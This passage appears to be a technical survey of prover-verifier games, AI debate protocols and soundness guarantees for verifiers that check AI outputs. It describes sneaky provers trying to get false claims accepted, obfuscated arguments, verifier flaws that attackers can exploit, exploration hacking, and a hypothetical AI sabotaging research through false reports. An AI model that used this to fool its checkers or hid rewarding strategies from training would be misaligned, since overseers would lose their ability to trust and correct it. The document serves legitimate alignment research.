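The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test cases, so the combined system lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit, because the prover in that game could not reason privately before writing its solution. The researchers acknowledge that this could be another major cause of the prover's low score.

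The experiment also doesn't show that the solutions became easier to check. The translations became shorter and more structured, but nobody measured whether people could judge them more accurately. The only evidence of robustness is the slower second-round attack described earlier, and nobody tested the final verifier against a separately trained attacker.

### Learning from the choice not made

In the tax-form system of Yu and colleagues, which has no sneaky role, the verifier can object to the generator's entry, and the generator then decides whether to keep or revise it.

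Each decision has two options, and a tax program supplies the correct entry, so the researchers can calculate the reward for both options even though the model chose only one:

| Decision | Reward |
|---|---|
| Verifier objects | 1 if the original entry is wrong, otherwise 0 |
| Verifier stays silent | 1 if the original entry is correct, otherwise 0 |
| Generator keeps its entry | 1 if the original entry is correct, otherwise 0 |
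| Generator revises its entry | 1 if the new entry is correct, otherwise 0 |

Training uses a version of GRPO that compares the rewards for the generator's two options, keeping the original entry or revising it, and rescales the difference. When the rewards are 1 and 0, the better option is rescaled to +1 and the worse one to −1. When the original and revised entries are both correct or both wrong, the two options earn the same reward, so the generator learns nothing from that choice. The verifier's reward depends only on the original entry, so the verifier can't gain by persuading the generator to make a bad revision.

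Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the verifier never makes the wrong choice at a local Nash equilibrium, and the generator never chooses the worse of its two options when one is better on average. Their training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and the proof assumes that this penalty never outweighs the benefit of correcting a mistake. Such a penalty normally leaves every option with some probability. In a choice between rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the better option by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With the paper's value of β = 0.04, this factor is about 70 billion, so the probability left on the worse option hardly matters if the model can recognise the better one.

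That condition is much harder to meet. The proof assumes that a small change to the weights can move probability away from the wrong choice in exactly the cases where the model makes it. No such change exists for a verifier that can't tell a correct entry from an incorrect one.

The equilibrium can also be inefficient, because the generator can keep making errors as long as the verifier catches them and the generator then repairs them. Yu and colleagues note that ruling this out would require an extra assumption, such as a penalty for each objection or revision.

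The experiments ended far from the equilibrium in the theorem. The last two rows of the table are estimates based on the share of test entries the paper reports for each type of outcome.

| | 4-billion-parameter models | 8-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without training | 41% | 53% |
| Best result from training the generator alone | 52% | 55% |
| Accuracy after training both | 53% | 57% |
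| Correct entries that drew an objection | 2–4% | 23–27% |
| Wrong entries that drew an objection | 13–15% | 27–32% |

At the equilibrium in the theorem, the last two rows would be 0% and 100%. The smaller verifier rarely objected, but its objections were fairly informative. The larger verifier objected to wrong entries only slightly more often than to correct ones. Successful repairs account for at most about one percentage point of accuracy in either system, so nearly all the correct final entries were correct in the generator's first attempt.

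The convergence theorem gives little reason to expect a better result, because it covers training over an unlimited number of steps with shrinking step sizes, and the researchers trained for at most 30 steps.

### Too cautious to accept good evidence

In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) divided question answering between two roles. They trained a searcher that collects passages from Wikipedia and a generator that either answers from those passages or abstains. The generator acts as a verifier because it judges whether the searcher's evidence is good enough.

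Let *s* be 1 if the evidence is sufficient, *v* be 1 if the generator abstains, and *a* be 1 if its answer is correct. Each is 0 otherwise. The rewards are

searcher: *s*(1 − *v*)

generator: *sa* + (1 − *s*)*v*

The searcher earns a reward only if the evidence is sufficient and the generator accepts it. A separate check determines whether the evidence is sufficient, so the searcher gains nothing by getting the generator to accept poor evidence. The generator earns a reward for answering correctly from sufficient evidence or for abstaining when it is insufficient.

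The generator can become too cautious, much like the code verifiers, because it only has to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, but has to both accept the evidence and answer correctly when it is sufficient. Park and colleagues counter this by adding three distracting passages to some sets of sufficient evidence, so that the generator learns to answer despite distractions.

They explain the effect with a small Stackelberg game in which the generator leads. Evidence has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and the generator commits to a threshold θ, accepting anything at or below it. A helpful searcher sends sufficient evidence that the generator will accept, and under the paper's rule for ties it chooses the easiest, at difficulty 0. A sneaky searcher tries to make the generator reject sufficient evidence, so it sends the hardest, at difficulty 1. Insufficient evidence is spread evenly over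 all difficulties. The generator's payoff is then

U(θ) = α(1 − θ) + β + γ*c* × [1 if θ = 1, otherwise 0]

The weights α, β and γ represent how much insufficient, easy and hard evidence the generator receives, and *c* is its chance of answering correctly from the hardest evidence. Raising θ lowers the generator's reward on insufficient evidence and brings no benefit until θ reaches 1. The generator therefore chooses either θ = 0, with a payoff of α + β, or θ = 1, with a payoff of β + γ*c*. It accepts hard evidence only if γ*c* is at least α.

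For example, if α = 1 and *c* = 0.6, γ must be at least 1.67. Below that, the generator accepts only the easiest evidence, while above it the generator accepts everything, including all the insufficient evidence. This result depends on the sneaky searcher always choosing the most difficult evidence. With other mixtures of evidence, the best threshold can lie between these two extremes.

The sneaky prover in checkability training tests whether the verifier accepts wrong solutions (soundness), while the sneaky searcher tests whether the generator rejects good evidence (completeness). A verifier trained only against attempts to make it accept bad claims might also need an opponent like the sneaky searcher.

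Park and colleagues used the distracting passages instead of training a sneaky searcher. On seven question-answering tests, their system based on Qwen3-8B averaged 47.2% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the best alternatives. Without the distracting passages, its average fell by 2.6 percentage points.

The main experiments used one model for both roles and updated it on both rewards at once, so neither role was a leader. In a smaller comparison, giving each role its own adjustable weights produced slightly worse results at first but better results by the end. Something similar might happen with helpful and sneaky provers that share a model. Park and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't guarantee convergence in real training.

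### What keeps the verifier from drifting

Joint training can reinforce mistakes as well as good judgements. If a verifier favours a certain style, the generator learns to use it, and the verifier then receives more solutions in that style. *RL Tango* (2025) also trains the two models in turns, each for a set number of reinforcement learning steps, starting with the generator. The generator learns from the verifier's written comments on each step of a solution. The paper describes this as a self-reinforcing loop in which each model strengthens the other. The training problems come with reference answers, a standard that neither model can change.

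The other studies also rely on labels from outside the game:

| Study | Order of updates | Source of labels | Past opponents | State at the end | Test of soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Verifier, then prover, both restarted each round | Known answers | Equal shares of all past provers | With SRC, attacks take longer and the two styles become hard to tell apart | New sneaky provers against frozen verifiers |
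| Hammond and Adam-Day, code study | Both fine-tuned from the original models each round | Program tests | Successful conversations from all past rounds | More accurate with provers, but debate drifts towards rejection | Ten repeated conversations with the trained provers |
| *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* | Translator, then verifier, both restarted each round | Known answers | All past translators, with most weight on the newest | Answers preserved; the second attack takes longer than the first | None after training |
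| Yu and colleagues | Both in every step | A tax program | None | Slightly more accurate, but the verifier misses most errors | None |
| Park and colleagues | Both at once in a shared model | Text matching with known answers | None | More accurate, with less needless abstaining | None with a deceptive searcher |

Outside labels keep a verifier from just learning to agree with its partner, but it can still use a shortcut. The verifiers that could rely on style had correct labels for every problem. Labels can also be wrong. Park and colleagues count evidence as sufficient if a passage contains the expected answer, so a passage that mentions the right name by coincidence passes, and one that gives the answer in different words can fail.

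The need for labels also limits joint training, since verifiers would be most valuable on problems whose answers nobody knows. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training on many subjects with known answers and hoping the verifier's skill carries over to other subjects. Their experiment covered only grade-school mathematics, so it doesn't show whether this would work.

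## From an equilibrium to a guarantee of soundness

Training a prover and a verifier until neither seems to improve does not guarantee that the verifier is sound, because soundness has to hold for every false claim and every possible prover. Training can leave the verifier unsound for any of four reasons: it lowers average losses, stops near an equilibrium instead of exactly at one, finds only small improvements, and involves only the provers it produces.

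### Average losses and rare claims

The verifier in Anil and colleagues' game minimises an average, so a claim that rarely comes up has little effect on what the verifier learns. The example below is a game with four claims and three checking rules. For each claim, one message is at least as persuasive as any other under every rule, so the prover always sends it. The table shows whether each rule then gives the right verdict.

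| Claim | Probability | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare true claim | 1% | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Rare false claim | 1% | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Common false claim 1 | 49% | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Common false claim 2 | 49% | Right | Right | Wrong |

A verifier that flips a coin between rules B and C always accepts the true claim and accepts each false claim at most half the time. Its completeness error is 0 and its soundness error is ½. The two errors add up to less than 1, so the protocol is valid, and repeating it makes the soundness error as small as needed.

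The average log loss of this verifier is 0.68, using natural logarithms. A verifier that uses rule A 96% of the time and the other two 2% each has a loss of 0.084, the lowest possible, so a leading verifier would commit to that mixture. It is right 96% of the time on average, but it rejects the rare true claim 96% of the time and accepts the rare false claim just as often. The two error rates add up to 1.92, and repetition with a majority vote would make both worse. The best mixture is invalid whenever each rare claim has a probability of 12.5% or less and the two common claims share the rest equally.

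After training, a dishonest prover may be able to choose which claims to make. It would then make the rare false claim every time.

### The published counterexample

Hammond and Adam-Day's general proposition is that once a protocol can make errors, being a verifier-leading equilibrium of the log-loss game is neither necessary nor sufficient for being valid. The four-claim game shows both parts, because its valid protocol is not an equilibrium and its equilibrium is not valid. Their own proof uses a different example and establishes only one of the two parts.

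In their example, the input is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the prover claims that it is odd. The prover has three strategies:

| Strategy | Message for 0 | Message for 1 | Message for 2 | Message for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Copy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The verifier can mix three rules: accept messages 1 and 2, accept messages 0 and 1, or accept everything. Suppose it uses the first rule with probability 5/8 and the second with probability 3/8. It then accepts message 1 every time, message 2 with probability 5/8, message 0 with probability 3/8, and message 3 never. With the parity prover, the verifier accepts every true claim. None of the three provers gets a false claim accepted more than 5/8 of the time, so the protocol is valid.

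Let inputs 0, 1 and 2 each have probability *a*. The parity prover loses only on the two even inputs, and its loss is

2*a* log(8/3) = *a* log(64/9)

A prover that switches to the fold strategy sends 2 instead of 0 when the input is 2, which lowers its loss to

*a* log(8/3) + *a* log(8/5) = *a* log(64/15)

The parity prover is therefore not playing a best response, so this valid protocol is not an equilibrium. That half of the proof is correct, although the paper's table of strategies lists the parity prover's messages the wrong way round.

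The second half of the proposition doesn't follow from the strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that when input 3 is very common, the only equilibrium has a copying prover and a verifier that accepts nearly everything. But all three rules accept message 1, so a prover with input 3 would rather send 1 than 3. The verifier does best by using "accept 1 and 2" and "accept 0 and 1" with equal probability and never using "accept everything". Its completeness error is 0 and its soundness error is ½, so this equilibrium is valid. The printed calculation assumes that the verifier sometimes rejects message 1. The proposition is still true, but its second half needs a different example, such as the four-claim game.

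### A game with worst-case losses

Hammond and Adam-Day's solution is to change the losses. Let E₁ be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and E₀ its highest error rate on any false claim. The new losses are

L_v = E₁ + E₀

L_p = E₁ − E₀

A rare claim now counts as much as a common one. In the four-claim game, the verifier's loss is 1.92 for the mixture that relies on rule A and 0.5, the lowest possible, for the coin flip between rules B and C. A leading verifier would therefore choose the coin flip, which is the valid protocol.

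The new game also lets the verifier ask questions over many rounds. In theory, this extends the problems it can verify from NP to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

They prove that, for any problem with a valid proof system, the valid systems are exactly the approximate verifier-leading equilibria of this game. The approximation is loose, because the prover may fall short of its best response by as much as 1 minus the lowest total error of any valid system. In the four-claim game, this allowed shortfall is half the distance between a perfect verifier and a useless one.

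The theorem therefore guarantees only that the total error is below 1. A verifier that accepts every true claim, but also accepts some false ones 90% of the time, still counts as valid. If the verifier instead runs the protocol 50 times with fresh randomness and accepts only when every run succeeds, it accepts those false claims about 0.5% of the time.

### Two routes to the worst case

Nobody can calculate E₁ and E₀ directly for a realistic problem, because that would mean checking every claim. Hammond and Adam-Day describe two ways around this.

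One approach is to keep training on average error and find conditions under which that is enough to guarantee soundness. The worst-case error on the training data must be close to the worst-case error overall, and the verifier with the lowest average error must also have nearly the lowest worst-case error on that data.

The first condition holds if similar inputs always have similar error rates and the data leave no large gaps. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error rate changes by at most 0.1 when the input changes by 0.01. By Hammond and Adam-Day's formula, 757 examples are enough to bring the two worst cases within 0.1 of each other with 95% confidence. If each input consists of ten such numbers, the formula requires about 5 × 10²¹ examples. Computer programs may not meet the condition at all, because a correct program and a faulty one can look almost identical.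 In the code experiment, the median bug changed only seven characters.

The four-claim game fails the second condition. A verifier that minimises its average error always uses rule A, which is wrong every time on the rare claims. Using each rule a third of the time would keep the error on every claim to 33%. More data wouldn't help, because the training data already covers all four claims and the average error is lowest when the verifier gets the rare ones wrong.

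The other route adds an adversary that picks one true claim and one false claim, and earns a reward when the verifier is wrong about them. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that the resulting game has the same equilibria as the worst-case game, provided the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last. If the verifier relies on rule A, the adversary picks the two rare claims, and the verifier moves toward rules B and C. The adversary then picks whichever common false claim the verifier misjudges more often. This resembles the spot-check game, so training could cycle.

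The adversary must also be able to produce any possible claim, and somebody has to supply the correct label. Labeling a program correctly requires knowing whether the code meets its specification, which is what the verifier is supposed to determine.

### Near misses, distant attacks and new provers

Even if every claim counted equally, a prover close to its best response could leave many of the verifier's flaws unexploited. Suppose half of all claims are false, and the prover earns 1 for each false claim that the verifier accepts. If the prover's average reward is within 0.001 of the maximum, it could still be missing a winning message for 0.2% of false claims, or 2,000 in every million. These unexploited flaws would not raise the verifier's training loss.

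A prover can also be at a local optimum while a much better message exists. Suppose the verifier accepts a 100-word argument for a false claim 10% of the time. Changing either of two particular words lowers this rate to 5%, but changing both raises it to 90%. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the prover could try all of the roughly 5 million one-word changes without finding an improvement, and there are about 12 trillion two-word changes to search.

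A global equilibrium would rule out such attacks only by the provers in the game. In Hammond and Adam-Day's example, the verifier that mixes its two selective rules equally has a soundness error of ½ against the parity, fold and copy provers, but a new prover that sends 1 for every input would get every false claim accepted. None of the original three ever sends 1 for an even input, so this weakness doesn't affect the equilibrium. A verifier trained against models of one size could have a similar weakness that only a larger model can find.

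### Prover-estimator debate

Another way to narrow these gaps is to design a game whose equilibria require less of the players. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* does this for debates in which the players break a hard question into easier subclaims and a human judges only the last subclaim.

Such debates have a weakness called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that everyone knows one part is wrong but nobody can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but factoring it could take longer than anyone can wait. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which.

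In the new protocol, Alice supplies the subclaims and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. Her reward grows with Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right. If one subclaim in ten is false and neither player knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again, the next error will be about 0.01.

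The guarantee applies to equilibria in which Alice leads. Letting her lead is safe here because, unlike the prover in the log-loss game, she chooses which answer to defend. If she knows the right answer, she can defend it, so she has no false claim to hide and no reason to stay silent.

The protocol has a number of rounds, *d*, and a stability parameter, ρ, which measures how strongly small errors about the subclaims can affect the main verdict. When its assumptions hold, an honest Alice has an expected payoff of at least

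1/ρ^(d+1)

against any Bob. If Alice is right on a fraction *c* of questions, some Bob can hold her average payoff to

*c*/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, honesty earns at least 1/4,096. An Alice who is wrong 10% of the time earns at most 0.9/4,096 plus η, so honesty pays better if η is small enough.

In this case, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right on 95% of questions only if both players are within about 2.4 millionths of their best payoffs, on a scale from −1 to 1. On all but about 2.4 questions in a million, Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim and the arguments must be stable. Because the 95% is an average over questions, Alice could still be wrong every time on a rare kind of question.

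### What stability requires

An argument is ρ-stable if the chance of a wrong verdict is at most ρε whenever each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε.

Suppose two-thirds of studies support a drug, and the claim is that a majority do. To reverse the verdict, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed. If Bob picks that quarter at random, each study's probability is off by 25% and the verdict is wrong every time, so ρ = 4. A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable. If Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely, every probability is off by only 1%, but the verdict is still wrong every time, so ρ = 100. With *d* = 5, the guaranteed payoff for honesty then falls to one part in a trillion.

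An earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses *marginal* probabilities, meaning the overall probability of each subclaim. In the 100-step proof, Bob's marginal probability for each step is off by only 1%, but his conditional probability for the last step is off by 100 percentage points, because he is certain that it is wrong if the first 99 are right.

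Stability affects completeness but not soundness. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol may reject that claim, but instability doesn't help her win with a false claim.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to build him. It constructs Bob by gradient descent, and each step requires the true answers to the subclaims, which nobody has. The bound on his size also includes a factor of 1/η², which is about 170 billion in the example above.

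The paper recommends using Alice's average payoff to judge whether training has succeeded. That works only if Bob's strategy is close to a best response, because a weak Bob could let a dishonest Alice earn as much as an honest one.

### The debate safety case

A *safety case* uses evidence to argue, step by step, that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI system to do AI research in an isolated data centre, where it might sabotage the work by reporting false results. The company would have to defend four claims:

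1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim makes an average guarantee useful. If the system takes 2,000 actions in a run and 0.5% of them are bad, it takes ten bad actions on average. Buhl and colleagues assume that these would be the worst ten available and would work together. The argument holds if sabotage would take clearly more than ten. Where a single false claim could do great harm, the company would need a guarantee much closer to soundness.

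The first claim has three parts. First, a pair of models with realistic computing power must be able to play near equilibrium, which a proof about the protocol could establish. Second, training must have reached a local equilibrium. The evidence for this would be diminishing improvement and outputs that look roughly reasonable. Third, this local equilibrium must be approximately global.

That last step is the weakest, because a prover stuck on the 100-word argument would also show diminishing improvement. Buhl and colleagues think the main danger is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids a rewarding strategy so that training won't reinforce it. They call this mostly a hunch and leave the space for supporting evidence blank.

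Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for strategies that the models have missed. One is to freeze Alice, train Bob further and see whether Alice's reward falls. Another is to sample many outputs from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much reward a thorough search should find. Both can miss an argument that the models almost never produce, and they expect to need new methods that examine a model's internal workings. They conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

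In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the institute's plans, Pfau points out that efficient convergence has been proved for convex losses, but that today's models don't have convex losses. He says the field is "pretty far" from training methods that come with evidence against exploration hacking.

Even the right equilibrium concept is uncertain. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, lists among its open questions when debate protocols fail and which equilibrium concepts fit interactions between AI systems that can make credible commitments. In the log-loss game, a prover that became able to make such commitments would have a reason to stop disclosing anything.

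### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that training could find the equilibrium, and they call it weak. The evidence is that a computer can quickly solve a Stackelberg game if the whole game can be written out as a table. But the time this takes grows with the size of the table, which needs a row for every strategy. A prover with 1,000 possible messages for each of ten problems has 10³⁰ deterministic strategies.

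Results about games in general are less encouraging. In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that finding a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games. A fast method for all two-player games would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, and researchers believe some of those problems are hard.

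Equilibria are easier to find in zero-sum games. If the game fits in a table, linear programming finds one efficiently. Prover-estimator debate is zero-sum, which gives it an advantage over the log-loss game, but much of that advantage disappears when the players are neural networks, because their losses aren't convex in their weights. Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved in 2021 that even finding an approximate local solution of a smooth zero-sum game can be PPAD-complete when a constraint links the two players' choices.

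Checking whether a trained verifier is sound can also be hard. A verifier is unsound if some message makes it accept a false claim. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that, for a common type of neural network, deciding whether any input has a given effect is NP-complete.

These results concern the hardest cases, so they don't show that any particular prover-verifier game is hard. Gradient training solves the erasure game easily, for example. But the results do mean that a long training run isn't enough to support the safety case's first claim. That claim needs a proof about the specific game and training method, or tests of the trained models.

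### A verifier that doesn't learn

Soundness doesn't have to depend on training if people write the verifier by hand. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train only the prover. Their verifier is a fixed algorithm with a mathematical proof that any prover has at most a small, stated probability of making it accept a wrong answer.

They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. The model gives an answer *g* for inputs *a* and *b*, along with two integers *s* and *t*. The verifier checks that *g* divides both inputs and that

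*g* = *s* · *a* + *t* · *b*

The greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6. It divides both numbers, and the coefficients −1 and 3 prove that no larger number does, because (−1)(48) + (3)(18) = 6 and any number that divides both 48 and 18 must also divide that sum. No amount of training or computing power would let a prover prove that the answer is 3, because it would need to write 3 as a combination of 48 and 18, and every such combination is a multiple of 6.

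Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to imitate correct answers, each followed by a proof that the verifier accepts. In one version, they added intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate the greatest common divisor.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
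| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

The best version proved its answer for 96.7% of inputs. For another 1.9%, it gave the right answer without a valid proof, and the verifier rejected it. Poor training can therefore make the system less useful, but it can't make the verifier accept a wrong answer. Amit and colleagues' proof that their imitation method converges relies on assumptions such as convexity, which real networks don't meet, but the resulting uncertainty affects only completeness.

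The guarantee depends on the verifier's code being correct. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) shows how to use software tools to prove that a checker of this kind works as intended. A checker is often much simpler than the program whose answers it checks, which makes such a proof more practical.

People can write a verifier like this only if they can state exactly what makes an answer correct. They can do that for common divisors, but often not for a program with a loosely worded specification or a claim that depends on conflicting scientific evidence. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that in future protocols, debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and debate other subclaims that nobody can formalise.
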